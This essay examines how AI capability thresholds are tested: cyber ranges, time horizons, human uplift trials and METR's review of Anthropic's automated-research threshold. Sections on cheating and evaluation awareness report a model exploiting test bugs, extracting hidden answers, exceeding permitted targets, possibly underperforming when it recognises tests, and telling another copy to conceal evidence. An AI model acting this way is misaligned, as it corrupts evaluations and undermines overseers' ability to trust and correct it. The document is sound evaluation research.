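P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. A model can sometimes complete tasks much longer than its horizon. If β is 1, for example, a model with a 10-hour horizon has an 80% chance at a 2.5-hour task and a 9% chance at a 100-hour task.

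The curve also averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer worried about one dangerous task can't tell from the curve how reliably the model would complete it, because the task might be one that the model always completes.

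The last step is to compare the result with the alarm level, which a careful developer sets some distance below the real threshold. A time horizon is a number, so the comparison is easy once someone has chosen the alarm level. OpenAI's Critical level is a written description with no number, so experts have to judge whether the results fit it, and they can disagree about words such as "hardened" and "novel".

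A METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and a single run on a difficult cyber range can last more than a day. Testers can save effort by starting with quick tests and giving the slow ones only to models that do well. A model that fails the easiest cyber tasks, for example, probably can't complete a 32-step range. AISI has both kinds of test, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty alongside the ranges.

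But a screening test adds its own misses to those of the test that follows. If the screening test sends on 90% of the models that have crossed the threshold, and the second test catches 80% of those, the two together catch only 72%. Screening also assumes that tasks people find easy are easy for models too. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers tests by an outside security company, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the "Easy" challenges, 15% of the "Medium" ones and 17% of the "Hard" ones. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard (39%) than on Medium (30%). Some of this could be chance, but the Easy results would have been little help in deciding whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed a harder test.

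### A clear result on a simulated network

In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. AISI had deliberately built flaws into its earlier ranges for an attacker to find, but it built no such way into Zero Energy.

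The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate zones, for corporate systems, management and research, with protections such as encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. The models started on a computer connected to the network but had no login credentials. AISI gave them only an objective, which was to gain control of the research zone by recovering a protected form of its main administrator's password.

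Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, after an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth early. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the cyber range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

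Several features make this evidence unusually strong. The outcome needs almost no interpretation, since a model either recovers the password data or doesn't. Nobody had planted a route, so the models could not have succeeded by recognising a familiar type of puzzle. The range was also not trivially easy, since it separated one generation of models from the next. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate under these conditions is above 78%.

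The result closely fits the second part of OpenAI's Critical definition, because the target was hardened, the goal was broad and, by AISI's account, the models worked out new techniques during the test. It is weaker evidence for the first part, which concerns many real systems, but it still supports the conclusion that OpenAI announced three months earlier.

It is less clear how far the result carries over to real companies. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring ability but means that an ordinary customer would not get the same help. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. This could matter a great deal, because a security team would have 15 hours to notice a model that spent that long inside a real network. AISI had also turned off one of the usual Windows protections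 for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on.

A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the network's outer edge. The runs are therefore much better evidence of what the models can do once inside a hardened network than of whether they could have broken in. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from inside separately.

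Other limits of the test may cause it to understate what the models can do. According to Help Net Security, AISI describes the results as a minimum, noting that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the centre commonly sees.

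### When the tasks are no longer hard enough

Zero Energy was informative partly because one model failed it and another passed. By late 2026, many other difficult tests could no longer separate the best models because the models scored close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath. Irregular's tests still left room for higher scores, since neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any "Elite" challenges.

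Saturation weakens a measurement before scores reach 100%. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't, to place the model's ability between them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could say with some confidence that the model was better than its predecessors but had little basis for setting an upper limit on its ability.

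The same thing happened with Claude Mythos Preview a few months later. METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The top of the interval is about six and a half times the bottom. If ability doubles every 105 days, as in the earlier example of a safety margin, a model would need more than nine months to go from the bottom to the top. A developer with a trigger at 20 hours could not have told from this test whether Mythos Preview had reached it.

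Because there are so few difficult tasks, the results also depend more on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) described in March a mistake in its statistical model. Correcting it lowered the estimates for recent AI models by up to 20% but changed those for older models less, because the older models had failed enough tasks to constrain the fitted curve.

The obvious remedy is to write harder tasks, and METR has done so. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. But long tasks are expensive to write and time, and people have to judge the open-ended ones. For one open-ended task, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it, according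 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These weaker results matter because most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark, and scores on such tasks may overstate what a model can do in real work. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On METR's software tasks, a model with an 11-hour horizon would be expected to complete well over half of tasks that short. The estimated success rates at OpenAI also varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users.

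The gap between types of work can be much larger than that. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. So a developer whose threshold is about automating AI research could get a false alarm from a software benchmark, even while it is too easy to measure the best models properly. Saturation and poor realism cause opposite errors, and there is no good reason to expect them to cancel out.

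### How much effort the testers make

A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and scores were still rising at that limit, so the 3-in-10 result reflects the token limit as well as the model.

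Token budgets can differ greatly between tests of the same kind of ability. AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens for these estimates. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so that limit would have stopped it about 3% of the way through, and AISI would have recorded a failure.

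AISI also used those time-horizon estimates to calculate a rate of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Because of that revision alone, a developer that tests every 90 days would have had to lower its alarm from about 77% of the threshold to about 65%.

The version of the model may matter too. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a snapshot from later in its training) finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. With so few attempts, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time even if both checkpoints were equally good. The newer checkpoint also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved that range before,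 so this result is better evidence of a real improvement.

Elicitation is hard to audit because testers can only report what they tried. If a better scaffold would have doubled a model's score, the results might not show it. People usually discover the gap only when someone else gets better performance from the same model, and by then the developer may have released it.

### When the model cheats

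A model can also complete a task in a way the testers did not intend. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbade. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but there are two other defensible ways to treat them:

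| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

All three rows use the same data. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. A run in which the model cheated does not show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Leaving those runs out is no better, because METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

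METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but the test METR had set out to run did not establish it, and the trend is a poor guide to the sudden jumps that a capability test should detect.

### When the model knows it is being tested

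Evaluation awareness can be harder to see than cheating, which is visible in the record of a run. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI and found that in 16% of samples the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. The figure for a checkpoint of the earlier GPT-5.5 was 43%.

The fall from 43% to 16% could mean that the newer model noticed tests less often, or that it noticed them just as often but wrote about it less. The 16% counts only what the model wrote, so it is better read as a minimum. It also comes from tests of how a model chooses to behave, and awareness may be more or less common in tests of what it can do. METR, which was measuring ability, gave no rate for GPT-5.6 Sol but observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment.

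A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, for instance because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. Recognising the test is not evidence that the model did so, and it may instead try harder, as most students do in an exam. A low score looks much the same whether the model could not do the task or did not try.

METR was fairly reassured by what it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model's misbehaviour was overt and OpenAI had detected incidents inside the company through its monitoring and passed them on. METR reasoned that monitoring good enough to catch these problems would probably catch worse ones, such as a model systematically pretending to share its developer's aims. It would be more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents already suggested efforts to avoid detection,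 such as when the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

Improvements in test results are hard to interpret. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Better training is a plausible explanation, but a model that had become better at recognising such tests could get the same score. METR thinks ordinary tests before release cannot rule out that models are learning to evade monitoring, and that checking this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

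When a model is aware that it is being tested, the results used for capability thresholds are mostly biased downward. The model can underperform to look weaker than it is, but it can't score above its actual ability. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, could not have got into Zero Energy's research zone without the ability to do so.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Even if a model tries its best and the testers make no mistakes, failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that a model has a true success rate of p on some task. The chance that it fails n independent runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence, we set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

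p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 10 runs and no successes, p is about 26%. A model that would succeed in more than one of every four attempts could still fail all 10 runs by chance and look incapable. With 100 runs and no successes, p is about 3%. When the number of runs, n, is large, p is approximately 3 ÷ n.

An attacker who fails can often try again. The last column of the table therefore gives the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, assuming the model's success rate is the highest consistent with the test failures.

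| Runs, all failed | Highest success rate at 95% confidence | Chance of a success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 12 | 22% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |

METR runs each task six times, and AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones. These numbers are reasonable for comparing models or estimating an average over many tasks, but they are too small to rule out an ability on any one task. If GPT-5.6 Sol made 12 attempts at Zero Energy, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, its failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 22%.

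More runs would help, and a company deciding whether to release a frontier model could easily afford them. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, a hundred runs on Zero Energy would cost about $17,000. Failed runs might cost more, since a model that never finishes may use up its whole budget. Doing only ten runs seems to be a habit left over from benchmarking, and a developer that wants to rely on a negative result should probably pay for at least a hundred.

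But the calculation accounts only for chance, and it assumes that the runs are independent and that the attacker uses the same setup as the testers. A token limit that is too low, a poorly designed scaffold or a model that is holding back could make every run fail, like the shared blind spot in the earlier example. The 3% figure would then apply only to the testers' setup and would not limit what the model could do when someone else uses it.

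This is why tests give much stronger evidence that an ability is present than that it is absent. GPT-6.2 Astra's first successful run established that it could break into Zero Energy, and the other eleven showed how reliably. People can still argue about whether a real company's network resembles the simulated one, but the model did break into the simulation. To conclude from failures that a model lacks an ability, testers have to cover every scaffold, budget and human partner that it might later have, including some that nobody has invented yet. The conclusion is safest for weak models that fail even easy tasks by a wide margin after serious elicitation, because a better setup would have to make an enormous difference to overturn it. For a model near the threshold, an ordinary improvement in the setup might be enough.

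## Trials and surveys with people

Some thresholds depend on what people could do with a model's help, so testing the model alone cannot show whether it has crossed them. For example, a model would cross Anthropic's May 2025 threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. The baseline was what those people could do with the tools of 2023.

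People using a model often perform worse than the model does alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), biology novices had AI help with eight sets of problems, including a test on troubleshooting virology experiments. The novices scored 28% on that test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Leading experts had averaged 22%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% alone. Some of the gap between the novices and the models may come from differences between models, but anyone who looked only at the models' scores would have badly overestimated how well the novices would do.

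### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. To measure it, researchers recruit people like those the threshold describes and randomly assign them to use either the model and the internet or the internet alone. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, on average, in other respects. Without it, the group with the model might do better only because more motivated or skilled people had chosen to use AI.

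The researchers also have to decide how to express the difference. A threshold written as a ratio treats a rise in the success rate from 1% to 3% the same as a rise from 30% to 90%, because both are threefold. But in the second case the model has helped 30 times as many people to succeed.

The hardest choice in designing a trial is which task to use as a stand-in for the real one. Writing a plan leaves out the laboratory work, and a laboratory task with a harmless virus usually leaves out obtaining the materials. A trial could therefore measure uplift on the stand-in very precisely and still leave a developer unsure about uplift on the real task.

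### The planning trial and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic ran a planning trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

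In the system card, the test results that a developer publishes with a model, Anthropic reported that the control group scored 25% on average and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 1.70 times as high as the control group. Anthropic's threat analysis had suggested that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was just under the lower of these two figures. Every participant made at least one critical error.

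These numbers are less precise than they look. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points for each average. Even if that margin is only the spread among individual participants, with groups of nine the ratio's 95% interval would be roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the 2.8 alarm level.

The control group's score of 25% also limited the possible result. Even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high, so the trial could not have reached the 5-times level. It could therefore only help to show that a model had not crossed a threshold, although Anthropic describes human trials as the typical way to show that a model has crossed one.

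Anthropic's other biology tests of Opus 4 pointed in different directions:

| Test | Claude Opus 4's result | Anthropic's level for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.53 times the control group | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant added risk from 5 times |
| First long virology task | 0.83 | Below 0.5 rules the threshold out, above 0.8 rules it in |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | The same |
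| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Virology troubleshooting test | Above the expert average | The expert average, which an earlier model had already passed |

Anthropic's policy covered mixed results. It required stronger safeguards if a model had reached the threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The company could make that determination for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4, so it released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards and called the decision precautionary.

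Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questioned whether the tests supported this decision. The tests did not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but a policy of "act unless shown safe" does not require such evidence. The decision looks right to me under that policy.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A better plan does not necessarily lead to better laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a much larger trial. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

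Between June and August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site brought 153 people with little laboratory experience to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand.

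Three core tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

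AI seemed to help more with the steps along the way. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

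The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard approximation, detecting that rise four times out of five would take more than 300 people per group.

The stand-in was also easier than the real task in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not make participants join the steps into one project. But participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

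### Why the models helped so little

Participants in both trials could use Claude Opus 4. It greatly improved their written plans, but access to it and other models made no clear difference to whether they finished the laboratory work. One explanation is that the work requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that a chatbot cannot easily teach. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation.

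Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' notebooks and conversations from the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, so most of the others seemed to have failed for lack of hands-on skill. The notebooks showed that many people had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked.

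Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so 41% is probably too high for the others. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, a repeat of the trial could show much more uplift.

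*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that inexperience is a weak protection against misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, so inexperience was still a considerable obstacle in 2025.

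### The "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which quick biology tests no longer showed that the risk was low, but no trial had shown that it was high. It cited this laboratory trial as its example of a study that had failed to settle the question.

A larger trial might have given a clearer answer, but only about old models. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to a co-author's account of its lessons for METR (2026). The paper appeared almost six months after the last session. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

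The trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for a frontier developer, but it also took a four-person team more than a year. The co-author therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check what the quick tests' results mean. A developer could then keep using quick tests as its trigger and adjust the alarm level after each trial. This works only if the developer can tighten its safeguards later, which it cannot do for a model whose weights it has published.

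Few companies were running human uplift trials in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed a trial only for Anthropic. The existing trials provide little evidence on whether AI could help teams of experts design new weapons. The co-author expects studies of that question to be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define.

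Even a clear result would leave disagreement about the risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. Their median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. After they learned the real figures, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

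Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the outbreak risk if a future trial found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it. The median estimate rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the forecast risk. A developer could use the same method to decide, before a trial starts, which result would trigger its safeguards. An unwelcome result would then be harder to explain away.

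### Asking people whether AI speeds up their work

Thresholds for automated AI research raise a similar problem, since they depend on how much AI contributes to the work of a company's researchers. Asking the researchers is the easiest way to measure this, but people can be badly wrong about it.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

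That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The intervals ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both results are consistent with no effect.

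METR considers these estimates unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the real speed-up was larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to account for the missing tasks and developers with assumptions that deliberately favour AI, and estimates a speed-up of about 20%.

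Surveys avoid this difficulty, since nobody has to give up AI to answer one. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Someone might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project. A threshold about faster AI progress depends on the value of the work, so asking about speed would probably make a model look closer to the threshold than it is.

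Even the lower figures may be unreliable. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR suggests that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more objectively than the people using the tools.

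### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, partly because the model could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated by then, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. In the earlier example of a safeguard that costs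 one twentieth of the loss it prevents, the developer needs to know whether the chance is below 5%, which it could not have learned from this survey.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's introduction said that Anthropic would use it to help rule the next threshold in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned about whether employees could judge the model accurately, given what its own trial had found about developers.

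Five of the 16 employees did not initially choose "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only the worrying answers is a problem, because it can correct people who overestimated the model but not those who underestimated it.

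Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. The error changed only one answer, but readers could not have discovered it from the public report.

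METR also objected to what Anthropic inferred from the survey. AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers completely, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Even a perfect survey about replacing an entry-level researcher would not have ruled out such a speedup. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and an answer option for chances below 1%. Anthropic has since gathered larger sets of self-reports, including a poll of 130 people about Claude Mythos Preview.

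METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use with no credible report that the model had automated a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. A reviewer of a model used only inside a company would have to depend much more on what the company's staff said.

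## Outside reviewers with access to company data

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied internal data at Anthropic to work out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The data included three models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this kind of speed-up, so METR could compare what it saw with a written trigger.

### How Anthropic worded the threshold

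In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Nobody argues that the models can already replace the whole research staff, so the dispute is about the acceleration, which has several parts:

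- **"Observe or expect."** Anthropic does not have to measure the acceleration first. A forecast is enough.
- **Double the rate of progress.** The company must make as much progress in one year as it would make in two years at the baseline rate.
- **Two baselines.** The new rate must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be double the fastest rate the company has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
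- **A plausible link to automation.** It must be plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- **More to come.** If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a company in a normal year trains with 3 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together give a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company that doubles its rate of progress gets an 81-fold scaleup in one year. More generally, a company progressing at r times the baseline rate gets a scaleup of 9^r in a year. At 1.5 times the baseline rate, the scaleup is 27-fold, a third of what the threshold requires.

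Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used the same figure to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic could still be below the threshold.

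Anthropic says this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and has revised it twice since rewriting the policy in February 2026. It described the first revision, on April 2, as mostly a clarification of how it would judge the threshold, with some substantive changes to match what it had meant. The second, on July 8, addressed a harder case, in which AI tools make research much faster but other sources of progress run out, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. That seems reasonable for a threshold meant to catch runaway improvement, but the revision also removed one way of crossing it, and came a week before the cut-off date for the company's next risk report.

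### From "not met" to "met"

Anthropic published that risk report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, and that its best task-based tests were saturated. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products. Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports.

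Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred. It also said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

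METR published its findings on November 5. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it removed the sentence about current models and announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statements are consistent because the announcement was a forecast for the company's research as a whole, not an assessment of Mythos 5.2. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

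The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment more systematically, and publish reviewed reports on its progress. The policy also has stricter standards for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic promises to delay development where needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but that condition is unlikely to hold in a close race. In November the company said only that it was evaluating the implications.

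Karnofsky had argued that a company finds it easier to admit crossing a threshold if doing so does not force a pause. Anthropic's admission, less than nine months after it removed the automatic pause, fits that argument. But METR had just published a finding that put the company roughly at the threshold, so this outside scrutiny could explain the timing equally well.

### What METR saw and how it measured the speed-up

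METR received most of the data it requested. According to quotations in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, computing power used in each area of training, staff numbers, internal surveys and a forecast for a future model. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, and two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration often met with METR's team. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out some particularly sensitive topics.

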